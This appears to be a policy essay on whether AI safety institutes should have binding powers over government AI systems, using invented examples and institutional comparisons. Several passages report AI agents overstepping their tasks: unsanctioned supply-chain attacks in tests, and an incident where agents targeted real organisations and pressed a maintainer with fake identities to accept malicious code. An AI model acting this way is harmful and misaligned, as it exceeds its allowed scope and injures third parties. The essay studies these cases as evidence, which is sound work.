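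| Government Accountability Office | President, with Senate approval, for 15 years | Congress, for reasons listed in law | No |
| European Data Protection Supervisor | European Parliament and member states, for five years | EU Court of Justice | Yes |

An inspector general works inside a department but chooses what to audit, and the department's head can block an audit only in a few cases, mostly involving national security. If an inspector general reports an especially serious problem, the head must pass the report to Congress within seven days. An inspector general could demand the benefits agent's individual test results and find the 60 per cent error rate, perhaps with technical staff borrowed from the US centre. But in January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without the required notice. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but did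 not reinstate the inspectors general, partly because the president could give notice and dismiss them again.

A fixed term helps only if the government cannot easily end it early. The head of the Government Accountability Office serves longer than any president can and may not be reappointed, so he or she has no reason to please the White House in the hope of a second term. The European supervisor can seek one more term, which gives the EU institutions slightly more influence over the supervisor.

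American constitutional law makes it hard to protect an institute's head from dismissal while giving the institute power over agencies. In 1986 the Supreme Court ruled that an officer whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power. In 2020 it ruled that Congress could not protect the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a powerful agency, from dismissal by the president. A US centre that could order agencies to stop using a system would therefore probably need a director whom the president could dismiss. An adviser to Congress could have a secure position but could not give such orders.

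Britain's chief auditor is an officer of the House of Commons with a single ten-year term, and dismissal requires the agreement of both Houses. A commission of MPs, not the Treasury, examines the audit office's budget. Parliament could give an AI reviewer similar protection and also the power to stop a system, so it would not face the American choice between the two. Without protection from dismissal, reporting to parliament would be less useful, since ministers could replace the reviewer before the report was ready.

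### Binding power without independence

A reviewer that depends on the government it reviews can still protect people if it has binding power and no senior official defends the fault, as CISA does when it orders agencies to fix security flaws. An institute inside a ministry could probably use the same kind of power to make agencies replace a model that leaked files.

Commerce Secretary Lutnick's order to Anthropic is a harder case. On 12 June 2026 he told the company to suspend exports of its Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 models and to stop foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic disabled access to both, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). The administration said it feared that Chinese or Russian intelligence services could get the models and that people could use them for cyberattacks.

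Although the order concerned a company's products, it shows how quickly political officials can stop a system, but not whether they will stop the right ones. *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a legal institute critical of the administration, argues that cuts to agencies and openness to outside interests undermine trust in the government's ability to oversee AI. The order also came during the administration's dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models. The security concern may well have been genuine, but an independent reviewer who published evidence could have made that much easier to judge.

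With government systems, the more likely danger is that a dependent reviewer will approve something it should stop. Suppose 20 systems a year have serious faults. Fifteen are small and would each wrongly cut off 1,000 people. The other five are large projects that ministers have publicly promised, and would each wrongly cut off 20,000. A dependent reviewer with a veto stops all the small ones but approves the five large ones under pressure, which protects 15,000 of the 115,000 people at risk. An independent adviser persuades agencies to fix ten of the small systems and two of the large ones, which protects 50,000.

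If the adviser could not change any of the large projects, it would protect only 10,000 people, fewer than the dependent reviewer would. But the adviser could still publish the error rates of the systems that went ahead. A claimant who had lost a payment could use them in an appeal, whereas the dependent reviewer's approval would give the agency a reason to reject the appeal.

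## The arguments for and against giving an institute binding powers

Most proposals to give an AI safety institute binding powers concern the companies that build AI. For example, the campaign group ControlAI wants the American institute to monitor developers through a licensing system. The case for binding powers over public agencies rests on four claims: agencies gain from deploying AI but bear little of the harm, an institute can detect serious flaws, agencies ignore advice when much is at stake, and no other body provides the missing oversight.

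### Who gains and who bears the harm

Suppose, using invented sums, that each correct suspension by the benefits agent saves the agency £500, while each mistaken one costs the agency £40 to handle an appeal and costs the claimant £1,500 in late fees, borrowing and lost time. Of 1,000 suspensions, 720 are correct and 280 are mistaken, so the agency gains £348,800 and the wrongly suspended claimants lose £420,000. The net loss is £71,200, but the agency's accounts show a large saving because they leave out the claimants' losses.

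Agencies bear some of the harm from bad systems. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal brought down a government, and Australia had to repay the money it had wrongly collected under Robodebt. But these consequences came years later, when many of the officials responsible had changed jobs. Other flaws hurt the agency immediately. If a model leaks the agency's own files, managers already want to fix it, so an order adds little.

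Officials can also be too cautious, because a chatbot's absurd answer may embarrass a minister, while few people notice the hours lost when a reliable system goes unused. The claim about incentives is therefore strongest when savings appear quickly and mistakes affect people with little political influence, as with the benefits agent.

### What an institute can detect

The UK institute has a good record of finding flaws in companies' models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities before release. It also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the public could use it. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model carried out attacks outside its assigned task more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. The testers had switched off the filters that normally block such attacks,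 so the result is better evidence of the model's tendencies than of the risk to an ordinary customer.

Finding the benefits agent's 60 per cent error rate would take partly different skills. The tester would have to know enough benefits law to tell which suspensions were mistaken, and think to check people with irregular hours as a group. The institutes have published little that shows whether they can do this. But the statistics are simple, and an institute could borrow a benefits specialist more easily than a benefits agency could hire experts in attacking models.

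One of the UK institute's tests also bears on its competence. In July 2026 the institute was measuring how well AI agents could hack simulated networks, and had given them internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise. In the most serious case, a model tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it, according to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026). The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

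The institute had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models. It admitted that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as the models improved. A benefits agency that relied on an old approval after its supplier updated the model would make a similar mistake. The institute also had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. The agents' behaviour began on 25 July, and general security monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July.

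Staff then stopped every run within an hour, and the institute published an account of its errors. It planned an independent review by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. By October it had done extensive work on its security and monitoring, according to the AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

The incident shows that experts in AI risk can misjudge a risk they create themselves. It is weaker evidence of how they would judge another body's system, because a reviewer is not trying to finish the project. The test was also a risky use of AI by a public body, so if the government gave the institute binding powers over such uses, someone else would need to review the institute's own tests.

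### Ignored advice and missing powers

Agencies adopt a high share of the recommendations made by bodies such as the Government Accountability Office, which is evidence against the claim that agencies ignore advice, but that share includes both easy and difficult recommendations. Robodebt supports the claim, but the legal warning that officials set aside in that case was private, and nobody had to answer it. Supporters of binding powers need to show that orders work better than advice that an agency must answer in public, which is harder than showing that they work better than confidential advice.

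It is fair to conclude that agencies sometimes ignore serious warnings, but nobody has measured how often they reject public advice on AI when following it would mean giving up a promised saving. CISA's figures suggest that a legal duty has some effect beyond that of good information, but they concern software flaws that agencies had no wish to keep.

Other bodies could act under existing law, which covers more than critics sometimes imply. In evidence published by UK Parliament, the British government argued that data protection law, the Human Rights Act and the public sector equality duty apply whether a public body uses AI or older statistical methods. It said the AI Security Institute complements the regulators with a deeper understanding of the models.

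But these laws apply mainly once a system is in use. Computer Weekly reported that the communications regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office and the equality regulator cannot refuse or pre-approve new AI products. According to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), regulators also cannot test AI systems before release. The main gaps are therefore the period before launch and faults that may break no law, such as a high error rate for people with irregular hours.

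An institute could fill that gap, but so could a new regulator or a budget office that used the institute's tests. Together, the four claims make a fairly good case that somebody outside the agency should be able to stop a launch, but a weaker case that it should be the institute.

### Responsibility for the decision

If an institute can forbid a launch, it becomes less clear who is accountable for the outcome. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants the government to decide which risks are acceptable, and voters can remove ministers but not a testing team. An institute would also notice the wrongful suspensions more readily than the fraud that continued while it deliberated. An agency head who expects the institute to catch mistakes may check less carefully.

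Supporters can reply that agency heads already work within limits that others set. A department cannot spend money without Treasury authority or keep using a building that fire inspectors have closed, yet its head remains responsible for the service. Ministers could likewise set a maximum error rate for any large group of claimants, and the institute would determine whether a system exceeded it. The agency would still decide whether to launch a system that passed and how to repair one that failed.

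This reply works only where ministers have set a limit on wrongful suspensions. If they have not, an institute with a veto would have to decide for itself how many are too many. The objection is then sound, and the institute's view should count as advice until a minister or parliament has set the limit.

### What agencies and companies tell an enforcer

A project manager may tell an adviser that the training data look odd or that caseworkers are approving everything, but has a reason to keep quiet if the adviser can stop the project. An institute with legal powers can make the agency hand over test results and logs, but it would still miss concerns that nobody has written down. The agency might also run fewer tests if the results could be used to stop the project.

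American aviation offers evidence that this fear is realistic. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a confidential reporting system in 1975, but pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no such power, took over the reports. It removes the names before sharing what it learns, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The system still operates and has collected a very large number of reports. The FAA kept its enforcement powers throughout, so aviation could have both candour and enforcement.

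Enforcement can also make people disclose more. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel examined a US scheme that gave lighter penalties to companies that reported their own environmental violations. Facilities were more likely to report themselves if they had recently faced enforcement measures, and also if the law gave them immunity for what they disclosed. The study concerns companies and pollution, and a government department has less to fear from fines, but the findings suggest that an agency might report a fault if it expected the reviewer to find it anyway and to be more lenient if the agency came forward.

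The British government is considering how organisations could report near misses involving AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Near misses are especially easy to hide because nobody outside the organisation has suffered harm and complained. A government that wants these reports could send them to a team that cannot give orders and is forbidden to pass on the reporter's name. It could still let enforcers investigate using other evidence.

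Tech Policy Press' *From Safety to Innovation* observes that institutes need good relations with AI companies to get access to their models, and that critics fear these relations could make the institutes too friendly to industry. If an institute's binding power over agencies meant that a bad result could shut a company out of government contracts, the company might stop voluntarily sharing unreleased models. The institute would then lose part of its original work.

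The danger would be smaller if the law required access. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the British government proposed a clause giving it broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their platforms, wherever the companies are based. A company could not simply refuse such a test, but it could still release its models later in Britain than elsewhere, or provide only the minimum the law requires. Testing terms in a purchase contract would not cover models that the supplier isn't selling yet.

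### Advice and orders on 100 proposals

Suppose an institute reviews 100 proposed AI systems in a year, and 10 of them are seriously flawed. If its review catches 70 per cent of the flawed systems and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the 90 sound ones, it will flag seven flawed systems and nine sound ones.

If the institute can only advise, and agencies follow its advice 60 per cent of the time, it stops 4.2 flawed systems and delays 5.4 sound ones. If it can give orders, and agencies obey 98 per cent of them, it stops 6.9 flawed systems and delays 8.8 sound ones. Orders stop about 2.7 more flawed systems but delay 3.4 more sound ones. They are better than advice if stopping one flawed system does more good than delaying about 1.3 sound ones does harm.

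The benefits agent would easily pass that threshold if it wrongly suspended benefits for 280 people a month and a needless delay only postponed some savings until the summer. An office tool that sometimes writes a clumsy summary probably would not pass it.

The threshold equals the number of false alarms for each correct warning, or nine divided by seven. The compliance rates of 60 and 98 per cent don't affect it, because moving from advice to orders increases the effect of correct and mistaken warnings in the same proportion. Which option is better depends on the accuracy of the review and on how many proposals are flawed, while the compliance rates determine how much difference the choice makes.

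The example also gives an estimate of how much candour an institute could lose before advice became the better option. Suppose averting one harm is worth ten needless delays. Advice then has a net value of 36.6 delays (4.2 × 10 − 5.4), and orders have a net value of 59.8. If agencies hide more from an institute that can issue orders, it catches fewer flaws. Orders remain better until detection drops from 70 per cent to about 46 per cent, which would require agencies to conceal about a third of the flaws that the institute would otherwise find.

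This margin depends heavily on the assumption that agencies follow mistaken advice as often as correct advice, which may be wrong. An agency knows its own service and can often tell when a reviewer has misunderstood it. Suppose agencies follow 80 per cent of correct warnings and 30 per cent of mistaken ones. Advice then stops 5.6 flawed systems and delays only 2.7 sound ones. If an averted harm is still worth ten delays, orders lose their advantage once detection falls to about 63 per cent, so even a small loss of candour could remove that advantage.

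Agencies may also be least likely to follow the most important advice, because they resist most when a warning threatens a project they favour. The next table shows the results of changing one assumption at a time while holding the others fixed.

| Assumption | Needless delays that one averted harm must be worth for orders to be better |
|---|---|
| Original figures | 1.3 |
| Only 2 of the 100 proposals are flawed | 7.0 |
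| Review wrongly flags 30% of sound systems | 3.9 |
| Agencies follow 80% of correct and 30% of mistaken warnings | 4.9 |
| Agencies follow 30% of correct and 60% of mistaken warnings | 0.7 |

The second row is a strong argument against giving an institute a veto over everything. Serious flaws may well be rare among ordinary office tools, in which case most of the orders would apply to sound systems. Flaws are probably more common, and certainly more harmful, among systems that stop payments or pick people out for the police. All harms also count equally in the example, but one flawed national system can injure more people than nine flawed local ones.

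### Whether a small staff becomes a queue

If each review takes 15 staff-days, 100 reviews a year would take 1,500 staff-days. One person works about 220 days a year, so the institute would need about seven full-time reviewers. That is a modest number for the UK institute but a large one for Australia's.

Fifteen days may be too few. The Dutch council on government IT completed 20 reviews in 2025 with 22.5 staff. At that rate, 100 reviews a year would need about 112 people, roughly the whole technical staff of the UK institute. The Dutch projects are large and the council also does other work, so an institute would probably need fewer people than this. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the UK institute's technical staff its most critical asset and warn against overstretching them.

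An institute has to do as much testing to give thorough advice as to issue an order. But an agency waiting for advice can usually launch its AI system without it, while an agency that needs clearance has to wait, as cloud suppliers to the American government did for FedRAMP authorization. Orders also create extra work because agencies will dispute them, and the institute may need lawyers.

An institute can keep its review queue short by taking on fewer systems and leaving routine tests to accredited firms, but not if ministers try to show that they take safety seriously by sending it every proposal.

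### Approval as a shield

Once its system was cleared, the benefits agency could answer every complaint by pointing out that the government's AI experts had approved it. In American law, approval of a medical product can protect its maker from lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that patients generally could not sue the maker of a medical device over its safety if the federal regulator had put the device through its full approval process. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court let a patient sue a drug company even though the same regulator had approved the drug's label.

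The results differed largely because Congress had passed a clause limiting state-law claims over devices but none for drugs. A law on government AI could likewise specify that clearance is no defence when a claimant appeals or sues. The institute could also word its decisions narrowly, which would give the agency a weaker defence than a certificate of safety would. For example, it might state that it had found no group with an error rate above 30 per cent in tests on one version of the agent, and list what it had not tested.

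An agency can also use advice to deflect criticism, by announcing that it consulted the institute without mentioning what the institute told it. A public decision with a list of conditions is harder to misuse in this way than private advice, so the objection applies to secrecy at least as much as to binding power.

### Helping to design a system and then clearing it

If an institute's staff suggested a safeguard at the design stage, they may be slow to admit later that it has failed. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar problem because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress split the commission in 1974, partly because critics thought promotion had weakened its attention to safety.

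The institute could put its advisers and its reviewers in separate teams, as the European Data Protection Supervisor plans to do with some of its AI work. In a small institute, the two teams would still share a director. Under a stricter rule, the institute could advise on a project or review it, but not both. If it had helped to design the benefits agent, a university or an accredited firm would test the agent and another public body would clear it. This costs more, and because the field has few specialists, the outside testers may be former colleagues of the institute's staff.

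General guidance creates much less of a conflict of interest, because an institute that publishes a method for measuring error rates has no particular stake in whether the benefits agent passes.

### Whether the tests can carry a veto

Some of the institutes' most important tests are at an early stage. The AI Security Institute's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes tests for signs of misalignment, where a model does not reliably pursue the goals people intended, as "still nascent". It is easier to test what a model can do than whether it will misbehave when given the chance.

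The institute's investigation of its July incident shows how hard such results are to interpret. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. An agency whose AI agent had failed such a test could argue that the agent had recognised a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating the bad behaviour as important evidence anyway, which is sensible for researchers but leaves room for dispute when a minister's project depends on the result.

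The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* mentions a debate over whether Britain should wait before creating a regulator for frontier AI, because safety standards and the understanding of risks are still developing. Arguing for regulation, the Labour peer Baroness Chakrabarti, quoted in Computer Weekly, compared AI with pharmaceuticals and pointed out that no developed country would do without a medicines regulator. Medicines regulators can rely on clinical trials, which researchers have refined over decades. But governments began to control medicines long before modern trials existed, and the need to satisfy regulators did much to improve the trials.

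Some tests for government systems are much more mature than others. Comparing error rates between groups takes ordinary statistics and a set of past cases with known answers. Checking whether a hidden instruction makes an agent reveal files gives a result that others can repeat. Tests like these could support a veto now. Tests for deception or hidden goals are less reliable, so the institute could offer those findings as advice until the tests improve. But the lack of a reliable test is a poor reason to launch a system that could do severe harm, because the agency doesn't know that the system is safe.

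### Three intermediate designs

A government could create binding powers over its use of AI without giving the institute a general veto. It could set up a separate regulator that makes decisions using the institute's evidence, let the institute impose a temporary hold that a minister can publicly lift, or require binding review only for a short list of uses.

The next table applies these designs to the same 100 invented proposals, with some further assumptions. The regulator upholds 90 per cent of the institute's correct findings and half of its mistaken ones. The minister lifts 20 per cent of correct holds and half of mistaken ones, and the agency then goes ahead with the launch. The short list covers 20 proposals, including eight of the ten flawed ones, and nobody reviews the other 80.

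| Design | Flawed systems stopped | Sound systems delayed | Proposals reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on everything | 4.2 | 5.4 | 100 |
| Orders on everything | 6.9 | 8.8 | 100 |
| Separate regulator | 6.2 | 4.4 | 100 |
| Temporary hold | 5.5 | 4.4 | 100 |
| Orders for a short list | 5.5 | 1.2 | 20 |

The delay counts for the regulator and the temporary hold exclude another 4.4 sound systems that wait briefly until someone corrects the institute's mistake. If averting one harm is worth ten delays, orders covering every system have a net value of about 60 delays. Orders covering only the short list have a net value of about 54 and require a fifth as many reviews. With the same seven staff, the institute could spend 75 days on each listed system instead of 15, and would probably catch more of the flaws.

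The institute could test systems and leave enforcement to a separate regulator. Australia plans to divide the work this way for AI companies, and the regulator that the Joint Committee on Human Rights wants for Britain could handle enforcement for public bodies. The benefits agency could then contest the institute's findings before someone who had not made them, and the institute could advise on designs without later judging them.

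Giving binding powers to a separate regulator would do much less to keep agencies candid with the institute if everything they told it went straight to the regulator. The institute would need a rule on what it may keep confidential, perhaps with an exception for immediate danger. The regulator would also need enough experts of its own to recognise when the institute's findings are weak, and parliament might take years to set up the regulator.

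*Tony Blair Institute AI Safety Work*, a forum post on a proposed national laboratory called Sentinel, argues that controlling AI will remain a research problem and needs "an unusually close combination of research and regulation". Sentinel would be the "brain" of a regulator. Close contact between researchers and the regulator would help the regulator replace outdated tests quickly. This matters less for a benefits system's error rates, which a regulator can check with methods that change slowly.

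One option is a temporary hold, which would let the institute stop a launch for, say, 30 days after finding a serious flaw. A minister could lift the hold earlier, but would have to publish the institute's finding and the reasons for overriding it. This largely meets the objection about responsibility, since an elected politician makes the final decision and has to explain it publicly. It also limits the damage when an immature test wrongly flags a sound system, because a minister can let the launch go ahead within days.

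The design depends on the minister who can lift holds, who should not be the one who promised the savings. If ministers lifted half of the correct holds, the design would stop only 3.4 flawed systems in the example, fewer than ordinary advice does. The rules would also have to specify what happens on day 31. If the hold expired, an agency could wait it out without fixing the flaw. If it continued until the agency fixed the flaw or a minister lifted the hold, someone would always have to decide.

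Rijo (2026) reports in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that the Joint Committee on Human Rights would require approval before anyone provided or deployed a system that posed a high risk to human rights. The committee found, Rijo notes, that public bodies already use AI to detect benefit fraud, predict crime and identify people by their faces in public. A short list of uses that need the institute's approval could start with these and any system that can stop a payment. Serious flaws in such systems are more likely to do great harm, and a short list could keep the institute's queue short.

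Agencies would have a strong reason to keep their systems off the list. If only four of the ten flawed proposals came to review, the design would stop 2.7 of them. The benefits agency might add a caseworker who confirms each suspension in a few seconds, then argue that a human makes the decision. The Joint Committee on Human Rights has already rejected that argument, holding in its recommendations on automated decisions that the mere presence of a human is not meaningful involvement. The list should therefore cover any system whose output normally leads to a suspension, even if a person confirms each one.
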